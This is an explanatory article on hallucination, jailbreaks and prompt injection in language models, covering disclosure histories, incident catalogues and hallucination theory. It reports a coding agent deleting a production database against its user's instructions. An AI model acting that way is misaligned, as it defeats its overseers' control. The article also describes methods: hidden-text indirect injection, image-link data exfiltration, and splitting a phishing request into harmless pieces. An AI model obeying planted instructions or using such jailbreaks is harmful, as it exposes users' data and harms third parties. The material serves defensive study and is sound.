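# Incidents caused by documented but unsolved AI failures: hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection

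## What hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection are

Hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection are three recurring failures of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and many office and customer-service assistants. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator.

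Hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection are failure classes, meaning malfunctions that recur across products because the mechanism is the same. An ordinary bug, by contrast, affects one program until somebody patches it. Researchers have described all three in public for years. Developers have made them rarer but have not eliminated them, and some researchers and AI companies doubt that anyone fully will, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection*. Meanwhile, people have come to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents and a chatbot's reference to a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers.

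### How a model produces text

Before text reaches a model, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in the whole sequence and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, how probable it is that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of such rounds. In symbols, the probability of a reply made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is

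P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The probability a model assigns to a text does not measure whether the text is true. If a model is given the words "The public library in Harrow Falls opened in" (the town is invented), it will assign most of the probability to tokens that begin a year, because that is how such sentences continue. Whether it favors the right year depends on what it learned in training.

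Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that converses, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. One common method rewards outputs that people rate highly and penalises those they dislike. The finished model depends heavily on its training data but has no archive of it to consult. Models "do not access that data exactly", according to the plain-language guide *Language Models* (2023). Refusal is also learned by adjusting weights, so even a strong tendency to refuse does not guarantee that the model will.

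A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token builds on the earlier ones, including any mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put together three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then justified it with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so at least some of the false statements did not come from a gap in what the model had learned. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which gives them a chance to catch a mistake before the user sees it, but they still write those steps one token at a time.

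### What else goes into the input

A chatbot user sees their question and the reply, but the model's input is usually much longer. It tends to open with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company behind the product places before the user's messages. A train operator might use it to tell the model to discuss only timetables and refunds, stay polite, and never promise compensation.

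In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for how its models should behave, a conversation is a list of messages, and the application labels each with its source. Instructions from OpenAI outrank those of the business that built the application, which outrank the user's. Quoted text and text returned by tools have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. OpenAI trains its models towards this ranking, but says its production models do not yet fully live up to the document. The model receives the labels and the text they describe as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a model makes no distinction underneath between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'".

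Two additions make the input even longer. The first is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, software searches another source, such as the web or a company's files, and adds what it finds to the input. This helps keep answers current and reduce hallucination, but it also means the model works from text that someone other than the user or the company may have written.

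The other addition is tools, which are programs the model can call, for instance to search the web, run code or send mail. The system prompt lists the tools and how to call them. When the model writes a message addressed to a tool, the application runs that tool, adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. A language model that can act through tools this way is called an agent. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent may send an email or delete a file before a person reads its answer. In its rulebook, OpenAI asks for extra care with such actions because they can be difficult or impossible to undo.

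### Developer, deployer and user

A model and a product are different things. GPT-5 is a model, in the example that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters, web access and other software. Different firms may also be responsible for each. The developer builds the model. The deployer offers it to people in a product or service. The user relies on what comes out. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, but a retailer whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model is only a deployer. (OpenAI's own rulebook uses "developer" for any business that builds on its models, which is confusing, since most of those businesses are deployers in the ordinary sense.)

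The developer, the deployer and the user each control different things. The developer decides how to train the model and when to release it. The deployer usually cannot retrain the model it rents, but it writes the standing instructions, called the system prompt, and chooses which documents and tools the model can use. Users control what they ask and whether they check the answer, but often little else. They may not know what the system prompt contains, or even that it exists. When something goes wrong, it matters which of the three could have prevented it.

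### Telling the three failures apart

The simplest way to separate the failures is to ask who, if anyone, is attacking.

In a hallucination, a model states something false even though nobody is trying to make it fail. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot when the Harrow Falls library opened, and it replies that the library opened in 1911 with a gift from a mill owner. The library actually opened in 1934, and the mill owner never existed. The pupil asked in good faith, no outsider interfered, and the answer reads exactly as a correct one would. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe such errors as "plausible yet incorrect statements" that models produce by guessing when uncertain, much as students do in a hard exam. A model that is unsure can instead decline to answer, which is called abstention.

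*The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the field has no single operational definition of hallucination. It proposes counting any text without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. This would include a summary that adds a detail missing from the original document, even if the detail later turned out to be true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a narrower definition from Merriam-Webster, which covers only false or misleading responses. Two published hallucination rates may therefore differ simply because the researchers counted different things.

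In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, a user asks a chatbot to write an email that impersonates a bank and tricks customers out of their passwords, and the model refuses. The user then says the email is for a staff training course, asks for it in several harmless-looking pieces, and gets it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such attacks have become harder, but that rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps still sometimes works. The user gets what they wanted, so the harm falls on someone else. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on planting security flaws in AI-written code, observes that the victim of a jailbreak is often unclear. In this example, the victims would be the bank's customers, who never used the chatbot.

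In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions in white letters on a white background for the assistant to send the worker's latest contract to an outside address. The assistant has a mail tool and sends the contract. The worker receives the summary and notices nothing. These attacks often aim at exfiltration, which means sending private data out of a system to someone with no right to it. David C gives an example with a different aim, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV so that a recruiter's screening software approves it.

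OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. The employee acts for the company but has to listen to strangers, a few of whom lie. The comparison is useful because it includes these strangers as a third party. A jailbreak has no such outsider, because the user is the one working against the rules that the developer or deployer set.

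Prompt injection can also be direct, meaning that the attacker types into the product, as when a customer gets the train operator's chatbot to drop its standing instructions and write limericks. This form is hard to separate from jailbreaking, and writers draw the line in different places. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, argued in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt from its maker, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety filters in the model itself. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a catalogue of attacks, reserves "prompt injection" for instructions that come in through outside data such as web pages and files. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) allows that a jailbreak can be a subclass of injection, or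 its goal. Official usage has also changed. An earlier NCSC post applied the term to input that the user creates, and the CyberScoop article still describes injection as a way past a model's guardrails, which sounds more like jailbreaking.

The disagreement over terms matters because the remedies differ. Warning users doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker. It helps somewhat against hallucination, because a careful user can look up the library's opening date. With prompt injection, the office worker could heed every warning and still lose the contract, because the instruction was invisible and the assistant acted before anyone could review it. So when an article or benchmark reports on "prompt injection", it helps to find out who supplied the hostile text.

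### Incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations

An incident is an event in which an AI system's failure contributed to actual harm. The OECD's policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it might. Its list of harms, as quoted by the legal-research site beSpacific, covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The system may cause these harms "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters for language models because a person often has to act on the output before it does harm, as when a lawyer files an invented precedent that misleads a court.

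A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has been hurt. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, defines "vulnerability" and "hazard" identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. According to the proposal, the difference is that security specialists use the first term and safety engineers use the second.

A demonstration falls between the two. Researchers show that a weakness is real by using a test account or a willing target. OpenAI describes a 2025 example in which outside researchers wrote an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring but steered ChatGPT towards submitting an employee's name and address to an external site. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's mail. This is strong evidence of a vulnerability, and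 alarming for anyone who had connected an inbox, but it is not an incident because OpenAI doesn't describe anyone losing data.

Counting demonstrations as incidents would exaggerate the harm so far, and a good deal of press coverage doesn't distinguish between the two. Counting only known incidents probably understates the harm, at least for prompt injection, because the record depends partly on which failures people can detect. A successful theft by injection may leave no sign that the victim would notice. Hallucinations in court filings are easier to find because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the citations.

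Demonstrations also matter because they are dated. If researchers published an attack in spring and a company lost data to the same attack in autumn, the company cannot easily claim that the failure was unknown, though there may still have been no known fix. The leak of the office worker's contract can be explained in two ways. One explanation is that no developer has found a way to train a model that never follows instructions in an email. Harm that persists mainly because such knowledge is missing indicates a knowledge bottleneck. The other explanation is that somebody gave an assistant both mail from a stranger and the power to send files, when the danger of that combination was already public. That was a deployment decision. A deployment decision is a choice to release or use a system, with particular permissions and safeguards, despite its known limits. Both explanations can also be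 given for an invented precedent or a jailbroken chatbot, though perhaps not equally well.

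## When a failure counts as documented but unsolved

A failure counts as documented if somebody publicly explained its mechanism or demonstrated it before the incident. It counts as unsolved if no known fix reliably removes it while keeping the system useful for its purpose. Both tests require judgment, so people who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether it passes, and therefore about whether to blame missing knowledge or the decision to deploy.

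### What "documented" can mean

Suppose the office worker's assistant has just mailed a contract to a stranger because of an indirect prompt injection. This class of failure may already have been public knowledge, and the particular route by which the contract left may have been too. Or a researcher may have written to the company months earlier to warn that its own product was vulnerable. A company that ignored such a warning has far less excuse than one that could only have read a general paper.

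One weakness in ChatGPT shows how these differ. Chat windows turn a simple formatting notation called Markdown into pictures and links. Injected instructions can make the model write an image whose web address belongs to the attacker and ends with the user's private text. When the browser requests the image, it sends that text to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, described such an attack by Roman Samoilenko, who used a one-pixel image and inserted the instructions into text that the victim copied from a website. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*, the researcher Johann Rehberger independently found the weakness in spring 2023.

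Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on Rehberger's blog, says OpenAI first received a report of the problem in early April 2023 and first mitigated it in December. The fix covered only the web version, and in a quick test 9 of 36 letters and digits still leaked, one image at a time. Microsoft fixed the same weakness faster, on 15 June 2023 after a report on 8 April, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. Other companies later shipped products with similar vulnerabilities, including Amazon's Q and Google's NotebookLM, which Willison noted in January and April 2024.

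The date a failure became public can also understate how long its developer has known about it. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reports that the firm told OpenAI about prompt injection privately on 3 May 2022 and received confirmation within 30 minutes. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same sequence and dates the public release to September. OpenAI therefore knew about prompt injection that summer, when a business building on GPT-3 could not have.

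They can also lead us to judge a deployer too harshly. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3 abandoning a translation task to follow an instruction in the text. The next day, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The AI Incident Database dates *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* to 15 September. The bot's failure was technically documented by then, but its operator had had only four days to notice.

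Hallucination was documented years before ChatGPT came out. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word for translations unconnected to the source text and showed that a simple search could find them. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, which appeared in February 2022, warned that fluent translations could misinform their readers. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and noted that users were reporting jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT's release.

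| Failure | Early public description | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2018 | Agarwal and colleagues, in machine translation |
| Prompt injection | 11 September 2022 (privately to OpenAI, 3 May 2022) | Riley Goodside; Preamble in private |
| Jailbreak | Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | ChatGPT users, as Greshake and colleagues recount |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues |
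| Data theft through automatically loaded images | By 14 April 2023 | Roman Samoilenko, in a note by Willison |
| Data theft through links | By 19 January 2024 | A note by Willison on Amazon Q |

### Four grades of "unsolved"

In September 2022, prompt injection had no mitigation worth relying on. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat older exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". Five months later, Greshake and colleagues found that effective mitigations were still lacking. Today, all three failures have some mitigation worth relying on.

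The next grade is a failure rate that is lower but not zero. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported agent failures offline, and 43 of their 108 replications depended on an untrusted instruction. In those 43, the harm recurred in none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 7% of GPT-5.6-luna's and 28% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The spread suggests that a deployer's choice of model matters a good deal, even while this class of failure remains unsolved.

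Some fixes work only in restricted systems. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that software that can check a model's statements against a supplied document can filter out the mistakes. That helps a summarizer much more than a chatbot that takes any question. For prompt injection, David C passes on a rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading an email from a stranger would then be unable to send files, which would protect the user's documents but might make the assistant much less useful.

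Other fixes work outside the model to keep its errors from causing harm. A lawyer can look up each citation. Amazon stopped its assistant from producing links. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic and others rely on account monitoring and other detection outside the model to counter jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues required a user to confirm actions, or tracked where data flowed, none of their five models caused harm. However, their user was simulated and approved only what the task had asked for. A tired person clicking through dialog boxes can't be expected to be as careful. Filters that matched the text of an action did worse because rephrased attacks got past them.

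A failure class probably belongs in the "unsolved" category even when a fix exists outside the model, because the model still fails. But any judgment of a particular incident has to take that fix into account. Although OpenAI could not have made ChatGPT immune to planted instructions in 2023, it could have acted much sooner than December to restrict where the chat window loaded images from.

### Unknown failures and skipped fixes

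SQL injection is the standard example of a documented failure with a known fix that people skipped. In this attack, text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Parameterised queries eliminate the problem by ensuring that the database never treats the input as an instruction. David C dates the first descriptions of the attack to the 1990s and the peak of attacks to around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves. By contrast, an operator hit by prompt injection before May 2022 could fairly have claimed that the failure was unknown.

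Many agent failures look more like SQL injection, which has a known fix, than like prompt injection, which does not. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The incident report attributes the deletion to development work sharing a database with the live site. When Wang and colleagues recreated the situation, current models wiped the live records in about half the sessions with a shared database, but in none of the 15 sessions with a temporary test database. The agent's disregard for its instructions was also a fault, and may well be unsolved, but separate credentials would have prevented the deletion even without a better model.

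The Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, but the incident may not belong in this category because it is unclear what kind of software produced the answer.

The philosophers Gorovitz and MacIntyre drew a related distinction for doctors in *Toward a theory of medical fallibility* (December 1975; journal version 1976). They wrote that medical error is usually attributed either to ignorance, because science has not advanced far enough, or to a practitioner's negligent or wilful failure to apply what is known. They added a third source, which they called necessary fallibility. Doctors treat individuals, and general laws do not settle what will happen to an individual whose history and surroundings nobody fully knows. It is easy to predict that a roasted ice cube will melt, but harder to predict a hurricane's path, which depends on melting icebergs, distant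 sea temperatures and much else. Their medical example is smallpox vaccination, which by their figures endangered one person in 1,200. Doctors could be confident of that rate and still be unable to identify which person was at risk.

For language models, ignorance means that no one knows how to train a model never to obey a planted instruction. Leaving the image route open after a fix was available looks like a failure to apply knowledge. Necessary fallibility applies when a developer knows that 1% of answers will be wrong but cannot tell which ones.

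The last comparison is the weakest, because engineers can run a model again on the same input and study what happens, which nobody can do with a hurricane. Some errors that look necessary may therefore be due to ordinary ignorance. Minogue (1982), in *Error, Malpractice, and the Problem of Universals*, objected to the medical version too, arguing that treating some error as a necessary result of inductive inquiry has counterintuitive consequences. A company that has stopped looking for the causes of its product's errors also has an incentive to call them "unavoidable". Gorovitz and MacIntyre concluded that injury is "no proof of culpability". That seems right for a single wrong answer, but it leaves open whether anyone should have sold a product with that error rate for that use.

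### What a failure rate means

Prompt injection also differs from smallpox vaccination because an attacker deliberately searches for the rare failure, whereas nobody is searching for the one person in 1,200.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of tries. If customers ask it 10,000 ordinary questions, about 100 answers will be wrong (10,000 × 0.01). Many of those will be on questions where little is at stake, and users will catch some of the rest. An attacker needs only one success. If each of 100 tries has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, then all of them fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. So

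P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the developer cuts the failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%, ordinary errors fall from 100 to 10, an improvement customers would notice. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries falls to about 10%, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63%, and if each try is an email, sending the extra 900 costs almost nothing.

The estimate of 100 ordinary errors holds even if the errors cluster, because it is an average. The 63% assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts rarely are. Wang and colleagues reran 15 of their replications 30 times each with one model. Every replication that had caused harm before did so again, and the rest again caused none. Failure seems to depend heavily on the situation. Sending the same unsuccessful email 100 times may therefore achieve nothing, while an email that works once may work against every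 customer of the same product.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which can raise the true figure well above 63%. But David C notes that this trial and error leaves traces, such as failed tool calls, and a deployer who watches for them may block the attacker before the hundredth try. Without data on a particular product, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Small tests can show no harm even when the true rate is dangerous. Wang and colleagues calculate that a replication with no harm in 15 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. With 30 sessions without harm, the upper bound is 11%.

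### How incident databases record causes

Gorovitz and MacIntyre complained that doctors kept no systematic records of their errors. AI now has several catalogues of failures, mostly compiled by outsiders. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, in March 2026.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes one way to code technical causes in that database. An annotator first records what the system was for, which is usually clear. From that and from similar past incidents, the annotator infers the likely technology and then the likely technical cause, marking each label "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, about an eighth of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were only "potential".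 Annotators assigned an average of nearly four technical causes per incident, so any ranking of causes would depend on how one divided responsibility for each incident among them.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody had applied any of the database's taxonomies to the whole database. They add that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that most incidents would fall under "other" in a scheme designed before today's language models. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

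A newer catalogue by Wang and colleagues classifies 199 agent incidents, of which 82 came from untrusted instructions and 6 from fabrication. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes of harm were agents acting on the wrong target, such as deleting the wrong files, and agents having too much unchecked authority.

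*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) finds a different mix in 150 incidents from systems with several interacting AI components. Hallucination amid irrelevant or messy material accounts for 8% and injected text for 4%. However, the paper uses a lower threshold for inclusion, counting an incident if it triggered an alert to an on-call engineer.

None of these counts can rank hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection by the harm they do. Wang and colleagues count only events in which an agent acted through a tool, which excludes cases such as a lawyer pasting an invented precedent into a brief. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) excludes most text-only jailbreaks. Its 487 records also show how much the results depend on who publishes. Only 2 of the 199 weaknesses that researchers responsibly reported to vendors involved real harm, compared with 87 of the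 92 failures with no adversary. Among records of generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 24% involved real harm, or 31% if records first published on Rehberger's blog are excluded. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as a failure rate.

The labels are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues had two AI models label each incident and a third settle disagreements. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with every root cause, but when the third model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents blind, it matched the original cause in only 55. Where a report named several causes, the team kept the one closest to the agent's decision. This rule is workable for testing models, but an earlier choice by the deployer, such as handing over production credentials, can go uncounted.

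Better coding of incidents would need evidence from inside companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of instructions to the people who rate a model's answers during training, which might have skewed the model's behaviour without any outsider knowing. A label such as "untrusted instruction" identifies a mechanism, but outsiders also usually can't tell whether the deployer had already received a report about it, because such reports are sent privately, unless the researcher who sent the report publishes the dates, as Rehberger did.

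## Why language models state falsehoods

Researchers can explain hallucination in some detail. They have proved mathematically that pre-training leaves certain errors in a model even if its training data contains none. They also argue that developers then grade their models in a way that rewards guessing.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published the proof in 2023, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala applied the same idea to the pieces of information in a text. If a calibrated model generates certain statements with a probability of one in a million each, then each of them makes up, on average, one in a million of the statements in ordinary text. Pre-training pushes models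 towards calibration because it optimizes them to match their training text.

The proof is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. One example in the paper is that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If the training data doesn't mention her lunch, the model can't determine what she ate. Kalai and Vempala also assumed that the training data contained no falsehoods, so the errors they predict can't be copied from it.

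How often such errors occur depends on how much the training data leaves out. A standard way to estimate this, which goes back to Alan Turing, is to count the items that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of the facts in fresh text will be missing from that data. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to statements it was not trained on. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

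Written out, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ F − M − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where F is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, M measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and n is the number of training documents. It holds with a probability of at least 99%, provided that no unseen fact is much likelier than the rest.

As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the proof counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a correct one. Still, in simulations by Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025), the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data, as the proof predicts. Miao and Kearns also deliberately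 miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate.

### Judging statements and writing them

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers all kinds of errors and allows for user questions and answers such as "I don't know". It links the task of writing a statement to the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the test statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random.

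Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it assigns the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is the model's miscalibration, measured at the 1/E cut-off.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test. There are E errors, so each accounts for 1/(2E) of the test. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The model therefore writes each accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

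The judge can also wrongly reject valid statements that fall below the cut-off. These rejected statements make up twice as large a share of real text as they do of the test. A calibrated model must place about as much probability below the cut-off as real text does. But it gives each valid statement there at most 1/E, so all of them together get at most V/E. The rest of the probability below the cut-off goes to errors.

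Training tends to make δ small. If δ were large, training could easily improve the model's predictions by multiplying the probability of every accepted statement by some constant.

The link between the two tasks helps to predict which errors a model will make. Spelling follows patterns, so valid and invalid spellings are easy to tell apart and pre-trained models rarely misspell. Counting letters is harder because the model receives a word as multi-letter tokens, which are a poor representation for this task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Birthdays follow no pattern, so neither a better representation nor more reasoning would help.

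### Birthdays, with numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues put the bound in terms of the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question the data answers exactly once:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples.

Suppose the training data states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so

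error rate ≥ 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ.

If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training data mentions them, a perfectly calibrated base model (one that has only been through pre-training) will get at least 18% of the answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a suitable training method can keep the error rate to about 20% in this example, so a calibrated model can come close to the 18% bound.

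The paper offers a rule of thumb that a singleton rate of 20% means a model hallucinates on at least 20% of birthdays. This rule leaves out the correction terms, which are small only with a great deal of data. With 10,000 examples instead of 100 million, the term containing N would be about 0.90 and the bound would be worthless. The 2023 formula works badly for birthdays at any scale because its third term is 300/364, or about 0.82.

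Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which fits the theory, because every capital appears many times in the training data. References to books and articles fit less well. Publications also tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, library indexes and bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low, but models have been notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

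Lawyers have filed court documents citing precedents that language models invented. Later opinions probably mention most precedents worth citing, so the theorem does not imply that a model would have to invent one.

### From "bound" to "inevitable"

The bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models, so it does not show that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and Vempala warned against that conclusion in the paper itself. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what it has stored, do sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, where "I don't know" is a much less common reply.

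Post-training can make a real model less well calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI data that both papers reproduce. The proofs don't set a minimum hallucination rate for the finished product.

Kalai and colleagues also mention a better argument that hallucination is inevitable. Other theorists have shown that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. On this view, a developer can always avoid hallucination, but only by giving up some correct answers. The program with the database is an extreme case, because it is never wrong but is useless for most questions.

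In practice, some models lose much more usefulness than others by declining questions they might get wrong. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of its questions. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and declined the rest, while Gemma hallucinated on almost 59% and declined hardly any. Llama was therefore more cautious than Gemma without giving fewer correct answers. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the benchmark's questions, which would severely limit their usefulness.

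### When a guess pays

Finished models still guess a lot, even though abstaining is possible. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens because developers choose between models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

Under ordinary scoring, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. If a model guesses 10,000 birthdays at random, it will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it will still rank above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

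The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The table gives the average score for three levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Random birthday guess (p = 1/365) | p = 60% | p = 80% |
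|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.99 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.99 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.97 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but under its marking guide, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

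In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored two points higher. With a penalty of one point per error, it scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which is better than both.

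The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked it whether the two answers agreed, and counted the question as an abstention if they didn't. This method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. But the model's score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 43 to 52, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%. When the question stated how errors would count, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero.

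This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution. It is weaker evidence that they are why models on the market guess, because the experiment did not cover how any company makes training decisions. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI during the project, and an explanation based on public leaderboards spreads responsibility across the whole field, even though each developer can choose its own internal scoring.

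### How often current models hallucinate

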